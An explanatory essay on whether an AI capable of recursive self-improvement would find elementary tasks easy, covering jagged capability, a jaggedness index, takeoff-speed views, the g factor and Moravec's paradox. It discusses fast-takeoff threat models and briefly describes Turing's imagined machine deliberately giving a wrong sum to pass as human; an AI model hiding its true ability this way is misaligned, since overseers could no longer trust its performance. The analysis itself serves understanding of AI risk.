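# Whether a highly capable AI would find simple tasks easy, and what uneven ability means for a fast takeoff

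## The argument from simple tasks and the terms it uses

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems take over the work of building better AI systems, each new system is better at that work than the last, and AI ability soon rises far above the human level. Mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have discussed the idea since the 1960s. Part of the discussion concerns simple tasks, such as doing sums, counting and answering common-sense questions. A system that could start an explosion would presumably have to be very good at AI research, but the record of actual AI systems gives some reason to doubt the natural assumption that it would therefore find these tasks trivial.

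In the summer of 2025, AI systems from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. A few months later, Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, told several chatbots that his car had to go to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether he should walk or drive. The Indian Express reported that the chatbots told him to walk, which would have left the car at home.

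A nearly identical question, about whether to walk or drive to a car wash, spread across social media in February 2026. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking, and that when the company Opper AI put the question repeatedly to 53 models, only five answered correctly every time. Some of the wrong answers were quite elaborate. One, reproduced in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), begins by saying that the question is trickier than it sounds, lists reasons for walking, and allows for driving only if the user has trouble walking. Li and colleagues regard the question as diagnostic because it is easy. Answering it takes no special knowledge, only noticing that the car must make the trip too.

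### Uneven ability

The olympiad systems and Weeraman's chatbots need not have been the same models. But the same contrast turns up within single models, and it had a name well before the car question. Andrej Karpathy, one of the founding researchers at OpenAI, supplied the name in a social media post of 25 July 2024, *Jagged Intelligence*. The best language models of the day could solve complex mathematical problems, he wrote, yet one had just failed to say which of 9.11 and 9.9 is the larger number. Another counted two r's in "barrier", which has three. Models that could identify thousands of kinds of dog and flower could not tell whether two circles overlap. Karpathy contrasted this with people, in whom he took knowledge and problem-solving skills to be highly correlated and to improve together from birth to adulthood. (Psychologists summarise the correlation between people's scores on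 different mental tests with a statistical general factor, or *g*.)

Karpathy may have taken the word "jagged" from a 2023 paper on knowledge workers, which described a "jagged technological frontier". Ethan Mollick, a co-author, mentioned the paper in a reply to Karpathy's post, and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across the phrase. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, concludes that the paper probably inspired the coinage.

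An elementary task is one that most people can do after ordinary schooling, such as adding two numbers, counting the letters in a word or answering the car question. Such a task may still be hard for an AI. A capability profile is a system's level of performance on each of many kinds of task, rather than one overall score. Ability is uneven, or jagged, when the profile shows expert performance on some tasks and failure on others that people find as easy or easier.

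Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to put numbers on such a profile. For each task they take the model's score *x*, subtract the human average *μ*, and divide by the human standard deviation *σ*:

z = (x − μ) / σ

The paper defines the jaggedness index as the standard deviation of a model's z-scores across all tasks, after clipping extreme values at a limit such as 3 in either direction. In its worked example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 1.99 on a mathematics contest, almost two standard deviations above human experts, and −1.02 on a set of visual puzzles, which gives an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scores 2.29 and 0.47, and the index falls to 0.91. The paper offers these figures only as an illustration, and two tasks are far too few to establish a trend.

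People are uneven too, but the measure defines the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses as smooth, so a model is jagged only to the extent that its pattern differs from ours. A model that beat people by the same margin at everything would have an index of zero. An index of this kind can show that a model falls short of people on elementary tasks, but it is much less good at showing by how much, because nearly everyone gets these tasks right and the human standard deviation is therefore tiny. If people average 99 per cent on a task with a standard deviation of one point, a model at 95 per cent lies four standard deviations below them and, after clipping, receives the same score as a model at 50 per cent.

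### Explosions and takeoffs

The idea of an "intelligence explosion" goes back to I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as "a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however ...". He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself. He concluded that an intelligence explosion would unquestionably follow, leaving human intelligence far behind, and that people would never need to invent anything again.

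Under Good's definition, the machine far surpasses people at all intellectual activities, which include addition, so it must surpass them at addition. The definition doesn't settle whether the same is true of a system that is only just able to set off an intelligence explosion. People disagree about whether such a system would need all the activities in Good's definition or chiefly the one he singled out, the design of machines.

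Later writers call the process that Good described recursive self-improvement. AI systems do the work that produces better AI systems, which then do that work better. The term covers more than a program rewriting its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a loop that includes AI agents, human researchers, automated evaluators and computing hardware, and distinguishes assistance with research from a sustained and largely autonomous process. Such a loop does not always lead to an intelligence explosion, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses the term even for cases in which the gains soon taper off.

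This matters because some version of the loop is already running. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that AI companies report that their own models speed up their research. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement that sustains itself and speeds up, so that ability soon far exceeds the human level. In that paper, a "software-driven intelligence explosion" is a loop strong enough to keep AI progress accelerating without more computing power or more human researchers.

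*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) uses the first nuclear reactor as a simple model of what separates a fizzle from an explosion, while disclaiming any argument by analogy. The behaviour of a pile of uranium depends on *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. The reaction dies away if *k* is below one and grows exponentially if it is above one. The corresponding number for AI is the return on reinvested intelligence, meaning how much additional ability a system gains by using its present ability to improve itself.

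Self-improvement might fizzle if a system that invests an amount of thinking *w* in improving itself gets back only the logarithm of *w*, then reinvests the gain. With *w* at 1,000, the first round returns about 6.908, the second raises the figure to 6.915, and the third leaves it unchanged to three decimal places. Yudkowsky counters that large gains in mental ability during human evolution did not require exponentially more selection. He adds that people have never been able to reinvest the gains from science in larger or faster brains, which an AI could do.

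The reactor also shows that the speed of growth depends on more than the size of the return. The pile in Chicago in 1942 had a *k* of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes, because a small share of the neutrons emerged only after a delay. With the same *k* from the immediate neutrons alone, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. AI research could be similar. If each round of improvement has to wait for one slow step, perhaps a long experiment or a decision that only people can make, then AI may keep improving, but slowly. Such a step is a bottleneck, a part of a process that limits the speed of the whole however fast the other parts become.

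Takeoff speed is the time AI takes to go from roughly human level to vastly superhuman ability. A fast takeoff takes days to months, rather than years to decades. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains why some people expect a fast one. If better systems raise the growth rate itself, growth becomes hyperbolic, and each doubling takes less time than the one before. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) contrasts this view with two others. On the gradual view, which it attributes to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, ability may accelerate dramatically but does so continuously and visibly. On the persistent-bottleneck view, basic constraints limit the pace however much AI contributes to research.

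### The argument and its three uses

With these terms in place, the simple-task argument runs as follows.

1. An intelligence explosion needs a system at least as able as the best human AI researchers.
2. Tasks that people find easier demand less of the same ability.
3. So a system that could start an intelligence explosion would find elementary tasks trivial.

The first step is open to challenge, since many middling systems might together achieve what none could alone. But most of the disagreement concerns the second step, which claims both that research and schoolwork draw on a single ability and that the human ranking of tasks from easy to hard also holds for machines. Someone could accept the first claim and deny the second. The meaning of "system" also matters. Morris and colleagues point out that a model with access to a calculator or a search engine may perform quite differently from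 the model alone, so long sums might be trivial for a system but not for the network inside it.

The argument's most direct use is to predict that when a system able to start an intelligence explosion arrives, it will do simple tasks reliably. The argument can't be used to predict when such a system will arrive.

Others reason in reverse that because present systems fail elementary tasks, they lack the ability that an explosion requires and are therefore far from one. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), two philosophers who reject this reasoning, state it clearly in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They write that if intelligence lay along a single line, one egregious error of a kind no human would make, such as mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle, would be enough to place a system nowhere near our level.

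The two premises entail that a system which finds elementary tasks hard cannot yet start an explosion. They may also entail that the system is far from starting one in ability, but they do not entail that it is many years away, because they include no claim about how fast systems improve. A single elementary question can also mislead us about a system's ability, whether the system passes or fails. Li and colleagues show how a pass can mislead by changing the errand. If the purpose of going to the car wash is to buy a gift card, the right answer is to walk. A model that has merely learned to favour driving will get the original question right and this one wrong.

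Finally, some critics of a fast takeoff bring up the argument in order to reject it. Their uneven-capability objection holds that AI abilities arrive at different times and levels, which makes a fast takeoff unlikely. They deny step 2 and suspect that believers in a fast takeoff rely on it. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that developers can train models to write code well because they can check code automatically, but that this does not show the models are advancing in the other ways their own improvement would require. Besides denying step 2, proponents of the objection must show that the lagging abilities are ones AI research needs, which skill at tic-tac-toe is not.

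One can accept some of these uses and reject others. Karpathy did not think the failures he listed were fundamental. He wrote that they needed more work, above all on the models' poor knowledge of their own limits. He was not writing about an intelligence explosion, but someone who shares his diagnosis could accept the prediction and still give the test little weight. Developers may well fix these faults before any system can run AI research. If so, the faults are weak evidence about how far off such a system is.

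Someone could also keep part of the test without accepting the prediction. Researchers constantly have to notice unstated conditions, and the car question requires the same skill, so failing it might count against a system's fitness for research whether or not step 2 is true. Miscounting the r's in "barrier" is much weaker evidence. Someone who reasons this way can consistently expect that the first system able to start an intelligence explosion will still miscount letters.

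Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject both the prediction and the test. They expect even the most capable systems to fail sometimes on seemingly obvious tasks, and they hold that such errors do not on their own show a lack of general intelligence. The qualification "on their own" allows for a more modest test based on many failures of a relevant kind. Their position also doesn't settle how fast takeoff would be, so someone can agree with them about step 2 without accepting the uneven-capability objection. But no one can consistently accept both premises without exception and also hold that a system that struggles with sums is ready to start an intelligence explosion.

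There are four views on whether a highly capable AI would find simple tasks easy and what uneven ability means for a fast takeoff. The first is that general ability makes simple tasks easy, so a system able to start an intelligence explosion would do schoolwork without trouble. The second is that what a mind finds easy depends on how it is built, and that how hard a task is for humans is a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine. Sceptics about a fast takeoff argue that late-arriving abilities will hold back earlier ones. Their opponents reply that a system with uneven abilities is enough for a fast takeoff, provided that its strengths include AI research.

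## The case that general ability makes simple tasks easy

The argument is that whatever enables a mind to do the hardest intellectual work also enables it to learn easy work quickly, even if it sometimes makes mistakes. A machine able to redesign itself would therefore get through schoolwork with little effort. In *Self-improving AI* (2007), the AI researcher J. Storrs Hall estimated that a human-level AI running at a thousand times human speed would finish a college course in ten minutes, including homework and research.

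Ten minutes at that speed comes to about 167 hours at ours, a believable workload for a student. Hall gets the factor of 1,000 from Moore's law, the trend towards cheaper computing. He reasons that ten years after the first human-level AI, hardware of the same cost would run the same software 1,000 times faster. This assumes that speed doubles every year, which is quicker than the law in its usual form. His estimate is for a "mere, non-self-improving" machine. He also assumes human-level ability from the start, which puts the coursework within the machine's reach by definition. The estimate is therefore not evidence that a system good at research would be good at coursework. A machine that got one sum in fifty wrong would still do so at this speed.

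### A learner without a ceiling

Hall's idea of "universality" connects research with schoolwork more strongly. Universality is a level of capability at which a learning program can improve itself without limit. Human-level intelligence does not guarantee it, since people might build a machine equal to themselves, which builds another equal to itself, and so on with no gain.

There are reasons to doubt that any mind is universal. Chimpanzees learn a good deal but will never build even a chimp-level AI, and people settle in adulthood into a fairly fixed understanding of the world. AI researchers tried for half a century to write programs that learn without limit. The two that came closest, Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, worked well at first but then stopped making progress. Inductive bias, the preference for some hypotheses over others that any learner must have before it sees the data, is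 a theoretical reason for doubt. A stronger bias speeds up learning but restricts what can be learned, so perhaps every usable learner is limited.

Hall gives six arguments against these. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction, would find any regularity in any string of symbols. No computer can carry it out, but Hall sees no barrier to ever better approximations. Living cells reproduce themselves although no factory can, so engineers' failure to build something does not prove it impossible. Evolution is also a kind of search, and if search always stopped making progress, life should not have advanced beyond single cells. Many people feel no fixed limit to what they could learn, given enough time. Humans have nearly the same genes as chimpanzees but have spread across the planet, while Neanderthal technology barely changed for 100,000 years. This suggests to Hall that our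 ancestors crossed some mental threshold.

He finds the sixth argument the most compelling. Individual scientists get stuck in mistaken frameworks, but the scientific community eventually moves past them and has no apparent limit on what it can learn. If people can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can build one that emulates the whole community.

According to Hall, a universal learner can eventually learn anything that another universal learner can. A system able to improve itself without limit could therefore learn to add. It would also have a reason to, since bad arithmetic would presumably be among the first and easiest faults for it to fix. This is a decent argument that such a system will do arithmetic reliably, though the ability to learn arithmetic doesn't guarantee that the system has already learned it.

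The argument is weaker for individual members of a community than for the community as a whole. Hall suspected that the average person falls just short of universality, and he wondered whether a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 would just get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 would take off. He expected the first human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers. AIs would have to reach the level of research scientists and form a community before each improvement could lead to further ones without limit. He therefore concluded that any takeoff would be slower than people had imagined.

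Hall expected AI to gain everyday competence before it could do research, as we would expect if the simple-task argument is right. But he also expected programming to come late, which fits poorly with the fact that developers can now train models to write code well.

### What test scores show about people

Hall's talk of IQ rests on a large body of evidence that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. At the start of the twentieth century the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single general factor, *g*, explains this. In his model a person's score on test *i* has two parts:

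scoreᵢ = aᵢ·g + sᵢ

Here *g* is the person's general ability and *aᵢ*, the loading, is how strongly the test depends on it. The remainder, *sᵢ*, combines luck with ability specific to the test. If the remainders are unrelated and everything is on a standard scale, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. For example, tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.6 correlate at 0.48.

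Full IQ tests typically have 11 to 17 parts, covering memory, basic mathematics, spatial reasoning and analogies. One factor consistently accounts for about half the variance in people's scores, according to the summary of human research in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* gives a range of 40 to 60 per cent. In *Analysis of rare coding variants in schizophrenia-associated genes and generalised cognition*, one factor explained 38.9 per cent of the variance among 76,783 people who took just four short tests, including tests of memory for numbers and reaction time.

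A correlation of this size makes the simple-task argument seem natural. Suppose arithmetic has a loading of 0.7, so *g* accounts for 49 per cent of the variance in arithmetic scores. People three standard deviations above average in *g* will average 2.1 standard deviations above the mean in arithmetic, with a standard deviation of about 0.71 around that figure. If the scores follow a normal distribution, only about one in 600 of these people will be below average at arithmetic. Someone who has met many able researchers, few of whom struggle with school arithmetic, has good reason to expect that the next one won't struggle with it either.

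Whether the next one can be a machine depends on why the scores correlate. Godfrey Thomson, a psychologist who spent decades disputing Spearman's explanation, showed with dice that a general factor isn't the only possibility. Throw a handful of dice and note the total. Leave half of them lying, throw the rest again and note the new total. Over many repetitions the two totals correlate at one-half, simply because they share half their dice. More generally, Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, derived the correlation for two totals that share *l* dice, when the first includes *m* others and the second *k* others:

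r = l / √((l + m)(l + k))

Thomson then invented ten "tests", each scored by adding up certain dice from a set of 145. Of these dice, 109 counted towards only one test each and 36 counted towards several, but none counted towards more than five. He and his students threw the whole set 36 times, once for each boy in an imaginary class. The scores passed Spearman's check for a general factor, although Thomson had built the tests without one.

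In the later version of his theory, the mind holds a large pool of independent parts, which Thomson called bonds, and each task draws on a random selection of them. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, sets out the arithmetic. If the pool has *N* parts and two tasks use fractions *p₁* and *p₂* of it, they will share *p₁p₂N* parts on average. The expected correlation is therefore

r = p₁p₂N / √(p₁N × p₂N) = √(p₁p₂)

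If two tasks each use a random half of a pool of 1,000 parts, each uses 500 parts and they share about 250, so the correlation between scores on the two tasks is about 250/500, or 0.5. No single ability causes this correlation. The parts are uncorrelated, so a person strong in one is no more likely than anyone else to be strong in another.

Shalizi (2007), in *g, a Statistical Myth*, made the same point with a larger simulation. It generated scores on 11 tests for 1,000 imaginary people from 2,766 independent abilities, only three of which entered into every test. A single factor nevertheless described 48 per cent of the variance, about as much as in real IQ data. That result was higher than usual, as the average over a thousand repetitions was 29 per cent.

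None of this disproves *g*. Thomson warned in 1916 against concluding that general ability is a fiction, and *Measuring mental capacity* describes a modern form of his model as statistically indistinguishable from Spearman's. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) reports two objections to Thomson's model from the psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck. They pointed out that some very narrow tests have high loadings on *g*, and that brain damage sometimes destroys one specific ability, which would be surprising if every task drew on parts from all over the mind. Van der Maas and colleagues are not sure that these findings are robust. Tredoux objects that any bond can, in principle, help with any test, so Thomson has only divided general ability into pieces and still assumes what he claims to do without.

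Van der Maas and colleagues favour a third explanation, mutualism, on which abilities help one another to grow. Learning language helps a child to reason, for instance, and reasoning helps with language. In their model each ability grows towards a limit of its own and gets a push from the others. With only two abilities, their equation implies that the final levels are

x₁ = K₁ + c·x₂ and x₂ = K₂ + c·x₁

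where *K₁* and *K₂* are the separate limits and *c* is the strength of the help. If the limits vary equally across people and are unrelated, the abilities end up with a correlation of 2c/(1 + c²). A modest *c* of 0.25 gives 0.47, again with no common cause.

### From people to machines

All three accounts fit the human scores fairly well, but they lead to different expectations about machines. If *g* is a real property of minds that causes good performance on every task, then a machine with a great deal of it should be good at sums. On Thomson's account, the correlation depends on which parts each task uses. A machine built from other parts might use one set for research and a separate set for sums, and then its skill at research would not be evidence that it is good at sums. On the mutualist account, a person's abilities are correlated because they helped each other develop. The abilities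 of a machine that did not grow up as a child does may never have helped each other in this way.

There is another difficulty even if Spearman was right. The *g* factor summarises differences between people, but *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* notes that it is usually interpreted as something at work within each person. Van der Maas and colleagues call a version of this inference a mistake. One factor can fit the differences between people even if the brain has no single general intelligence module. If everyone had the same two unconnected modules and good nutrition improved both, scores on the two would still correlate.

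The correlations aren't constant even among people. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* compares Austrian test-takers from 2005, 2011 and 2018, and finds that scores rose while the correlations between the tests weakened. Only measurements of AI systems can show whether their scores on different benchmarks correlate. Until someone has made those measurements for a given kind of system, a high score on one test is a poor guide to its scores on others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue, for example, that an AI's excellent performance on IQ tests does not justify assumptions about its other abilities.

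Thomson's model, however, supports the case for general ability more than it first seems to. Suppose that research draws on 90 per cent of the parts of a mind and arithmetic on 10 per cent. The correlation between them is only √(0.9 × 0.1), or 0.3, yet research uses, on average, 90 per cent of the parts that arithmetic uses. So if a mind is made of many parts, roughly as the economist Robin Hanson pictures intelligence, it may still need most of what it uses for arithmetic in order to do research. On this version of the view, hard work includes easy work, whether or not a single ability lies behind both. This argument is better than the one from *g*, but it depends on the same overlap holding in a machine, which human test scores cannot establish.

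### Whether intelligence is general at all

In a 2017 essay against the possibility of an intelligence explosion, François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, went further than Thomson and denied that general intelligence exists. Yudkowsky, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

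Chollet appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. He argued that intelligence is always specialised for a particular problem, such as being an octopus or being human. A human brain placed in an octopus's body, for example, might not survive more than a few days.

Yudkowsky replied that the theorem averages over worlds in which the past gives no guide to the future, and that we do not live in one. He illustrated this with a coin that may be biased. One way to predict the next toss is always to give heads a probability of 0.73. Another is Laplace's rule of succession, which after *M* heads and *N* tails gives heads a probability of

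(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

If the coin's true bias is 0.73, the fixed rule is exactly right from the first toss. Laplace's rule starts at one-half, but it comes close within a dozen tosses or so and very close after a couple of hundred. If the true bias is 0.07, Laplace's rule approaches that too, while the fixed rule stays wrong. A person is more general still and will notice when a coin repeats the pattern heads, tails, tails, whereas Laplace's rule only approaches a one-third chance of heads. Yudkowsky considers a mind more general if it does well in a wider range of the environments that a world like ours produces, and observes that people, unlike octopuses, can work on the Moon.

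I think the argument succeeds as a reply to Chollet's use of "no free lunch", though a reader who wants a theorem may find its stopping point strange.

The general rule does worse than the specialised one at first but catches up with a little practice. A general mind should therefore learn simple tasks quickly, though it may not be good at them from the start. It may never match a device built for one task, just as mathematicians don't add as well as pocket calculators.

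Yudkowsky concedes that the part of the human brain that controls movement may be like the fixed rule, unable to adapt to an octopus's eight arms. He doubts that this matters, because people at a console could learn to steer an octopus-like robot by deliberate effort, much as they learned to fly aeroplanes, or could use machine learning to work out the controls. In his view, a general mind may therefore contain narrow and inflexible parts, as long as it can find ways around them.

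### The researcher with a calculator

Chollet also wrote that human intelligence lies largely outside the brain, in tools and culture. Yudkowsky asked why this should slow down an AI with a fast, continuous connection to its own "onboard cognitive tools". They disagree about takeoff, but neither expects a capable mind to do everything without tools. This suggests a version of the simple-task argument that does not depend on *g*.

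Good researchers make slips in arithmetic, but they know they do, so they use a calculator when a sum matters, ask whether the result is plausible, and recheck anything surprising. Research depends on such habits because an early mistake in a long chain of steps can spoil everything after it. Suppose a project takes 200 steps and a system gets each one wrong 2 per cent of the time. Without checks, it will finish with no errors less than 2 per cent of the time, since 0.98²⁰⁰ is about 0.018. If it catches and corrects 95 per cent of its mistakes, the error rate per step falls to 0.1 per cent and its chance of an error-free project rises to about 82 per cent, even though its first attempts at each step are no better.

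If a system with no tools gets a sum wrong, that is evidence of weak arithmetic, which a calculator would fix. But if the system has a calculator and time to use it, and still gives the wrong sum, then it either did not suspect a mistake or suspected one and did nothing. Either fault would damage its research. Tredoux makes a related argument against Thomson, that using more parts of the mind on a problem does not help when its steps depend on one another, because something has to organise the work. He holds that an explanation of general intelligence must include this organising.

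A sceptic who thinks present systems are far from an intelligence explosion could test them on this basis by giving an AI agent a long research task with elementary ones inside it. These might include a column to add up, some entries to count, and a plan with an unstated condition like the one in the car-wash question. The agent would be able to run code and review its work, and would be told that mistakes have serious consequences. The sceptic would then count the elementary errors in the finished work, ignoring any the agent corrected along the way. If many remained, the sceptic would conclude that the agent was not fit to run AI research unsupervised, however impressive its best results.

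The car-wash answers and the failures on Karpathy's list are some evidence for the sceptic's view, because the models did not notice their own mistakes, but they are much weaker evidence than errors that remain after a model has checked its work with tools. There is little reason for a chat assistant to check its answer to a one-line question, and a calculator would not have helped with the car-wash question.

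Even the full test assumes that the system could check its work and had reason to, since people also leave mistakes in work they think unimportant. A pass would prove little if developers had trained the system to call a calculator whenever a number appeared. The sceptic also assumes that the system under test has to do the checking itself. In the scientific community that Hall describes, individuals often miss their own errors and others find them. A group of AI agents might also check one another's work, so the fair test would be of the group's finished work.

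The most doubtful assumption is that self-monitoring is a general ability, so a system that fails to check its sums will also fail to check its experiments. This applies Spearman's claim to checking. A system might check every line of a proof but not recount the letters in a word. If checking consists of many separate habits, an uncorrected mistake in a sum is mainly evidence about how the system checks sums, and the sceptic will have to look for uncorrected errors in its research.

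## The case that what is easy depends on how a mind is built

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter suggested that a thinking computer might not be able to add fast. Human brains also consist of parts that do elaborate calculations, but people can't load a grocery bill into their neurons and read off the total. They add at the level where they think, and at that level a number has many associations. The number 2 brings to mind couples, dominoes, evenness and the word "too". Hofstadter expected a program with concepts this rich to add about as slowly as a person does, and for similar reasons, however fast its circuits were.

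If he was right, how easy a task is depends on the mind doing it, and step 2 of the simple-task argument fails. People find sums easier than research because of how human minds work, and the order might be different for a machine.

A mind need not inherit the abilities of its hardware. An example in Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) helps to show why, though he used it to make another point. He described a wheel that makes a third of a turn every second unless a lever holds it, with a lamp that lights in one of the three positions. A digital computer can imitate the wheel exactly by looking up each new position in a small table. The imitation wheel can't add, even though the computer running it can multiply ten-digit numbers. Likewise, a computer that imitated someone's brain neuron by neuron would forget to carry the one whenever that person would have, even though the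 imitation itself would require an enormous amount of flawless arithmetic.

In the same paper, Turing proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. In one of his sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and after about 30 seconds gets the answer 105621. The correct sum is 105721. The mistake may be a forgotten carry from the tens to the hundreds, which would produce exactly the figure Turing printed.

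The slip is more likely a disguise than a misprint, because Turing assumed that the machine would do best to give the answers a person would naturally give. He also wrote that a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away at once by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic. Turing was therefore imagining a machine that adds well and hides it, while Hofstadter's machine really does add badly, though an interrogator would see the same wrong answer from both.

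### Moravec's paradox

Hofstadter's argument leaves open which tasks a given mind will find hard. The best-known answer is Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers do well at things people find hard, such as logic, and badly at things people find easy, such as seeing and walking.

The roboticist Hans Moravec at first attributed this mainly to a lack of computing power. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978) noted that programs could already do algebra and calculus better in many ways than most people experienced in those fields, while seeing, hearing and common-sense reasoning had been the greatest disappointments. Moravec estimated that human vision performs 10,000 simple operations a second, such as finding edges, each on an image of a million points. The PDP-10, then the standard computer in AI research, needed at least 160 seconds for one such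 operation, which made it at least 1.6 million times too slow (10,000 × 160).

Early work on robots made it obvious that computers were better at reasoning than at seeing and handling objects. In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and mechanical arms to their computers. Moravec recalled in *The Universal Robot* that the pure reasoning programs performed about as well as college freshmen, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely.

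In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec added an evolutionary explanation. Perception and movement have been evolving for a billion years, and abstract thought for perhaps less than 100,000. People are so good at the old skills that they don't notice how difficult they are, whereas reasoning seems difficult only because people have not yet mastered it.

Arithmetic is more recent still. *Ripples and Puddles* (Moravec, 2000) argues that clerical work is hard more because of all the thought a clerk must suppress than because of the little thought the work uses. A clerk must ignore the noise down the hall and the feel of the chair. Distraction matters more in arithmetic than in gathering berries, because one missed digit can ruin a calculation while a dropped berry does no harm. The few cogwheels in Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century calculator add better than a person because nothing in the machine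 has to be suppressed.

Erdil (2024) points out in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that a skill's age can't be the whole explanation. Basic communication is a very old skill, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil therefore adds a second condition, that the skill must have been under strong selection pressure to keep improving. He also argues that evolution can have given the brain its layout and its way of learning, but very little stored experience, because the genome is too small. The human genome holds less than one gigabyte, while the brain has about 100 trillion connections, and recording the strength of each in a single byte would take 100 terabytes.

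Erdil suggests that old skills such as seeing and walking look easy because natural selection has left people with much the same ability at them, and we tend to judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers outdo everyone else. If so, the human ranking of tasks from easy to hard partly reflects how much people differ at them, and there is no reason to expect the same ranking for a machine.

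### The paradox as a forecast

Taken as a forecast, the paradox implies that machines will master reasoning before perception and movement. Erdil expected AI to take over the abstract parts of research, including AI research, along with software engineering and much digital art, before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons. (The place of AI research on his list matters to people who expect a sudden jump in ability.)

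Past forecasts of this kind have a mixed record. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan observes that people used to cite computer vision as a hard problem for AI, as they now cite robotics. Then, around 2012 and 2013, deep learning dramatically improved object recognition. Researchers had worked out most of the underlying science in the 1980s, before *Mind Children* appeared, but had not yet thought of using graphics processors.

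This is stronger evidence against the slogan that perception is hard for machines than against Moravec, who had been saying since the 1970s that vision needed vastly more computing power. According to *Robot Predictions Evolution*, robots also began to succeed at tasks such as fast long-distance driving in the 1990s, as the computers available to them sped up from about one million to 100 million instructions per second.

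Moravec's own forecast from 2000 has been less accurate. He expected the most important route to human-level AI to be through robots. Their perception would improve in stages like those of animal evolution, and humanlike reasoning would arrive only in the fourth generation. He thought reasoning programs would continue to lack comprehensive verbal common sense in the coming decades. He may have been right about the programs he had in mind, which follow explicit rules. But fluent chatbots arrived before general-purpose household robots, the reverse of the order he expected. Erdil's version fits this better because language evolved recently, though he was explaining the success of chatbots after the fact.

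People also take comfort from the paradox, reasoning that if humans and machines have opposite strengths, a human and a machine working together should keep beating either alone. One writer in the online discussion *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic* replies that such teams had an advantage in chess for only a short time, and in Go extremely briefly or never.

Narayanan's more basic objection is that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. Many tasks, such as judging how bright an image is, are easy for both people and machines, and many others, such as predicting stock prices, are hard for both. Researchers mostly discuss the remaining tasks, which are easy for one and hard for the other, so difficulty for people and difficulty for machines are bound to look opposed.

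An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that of 1,000 tasks, 700 are easy for both people and machines and 200 are hard for both. Another 50 are easy only for people and 50 only for machines. Across all 1,000 tasks, the correlation between human and machine difficulty is about +0.73. Someone who looked only at the 100 tasks that are easy for one group and hard for the other would find a correlation of −1.

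This partly defends step 2. Human difficulty could be a decent guide to machine difficulty over the whole range of tasks, and Erdil also rejects the idea that the two are unrelated. But a general tendency isn't enough to support the simple-task argument, which is about particular tasks, such as sums and letter-counting. These could be exceptions even if the overall correlation is strong.

Narayanan also doubts that abstract reasoning is a separate skill that a machine could acquire in isolation. Programs that reason well within fixed rules, as in chess, have tended to fail in open-ended settings, where reasoning needs common sense. He is therefore closer to the defenders of the simple-task argument than his attack on the human ranking might suggest. By his reasoning, the car-wash question tests fitness for research better than mental arithmetic does.

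### Chess and the opposite mistake

A few lines from his question about addition, Hofstadter asked whether chess programs would ever be able to beat anyone. He guessed that such programs might exist, but that they would have general intelligence and might turn down a game because they were bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis returned to this guess in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, after Garry Kasparov, the world champion, had won a match against IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. Davis considered the guess thoroughly disproved despite Kasparov's win, because Deep Blue could already beat almost anyone. In 1997 it beat Kasparov too. Deep Blue could only produce extremely good moves. It had no idea of poetry and could not answer elementary questions about chess, such as whether a bishop on a black square will ever stand on a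 white one.

Hofstadter had allowed that a general intelligence might be bad at an easy task, but not that a machine without general intelligence might excel at a hard one. Both possibilities follow from the idea that difficulty depends on how a mind works. A person needs general intelligence to play chess at Kasparov's level because people can't examine millions of positions. Deep Blue could, so it didn't need general intelligence.

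People could make the same mistake about AI research. The best human researchers have broad abilities, but a machine might not need them to do the same work. However, research may not resemble chess, which has fixed rules and a clear winner.

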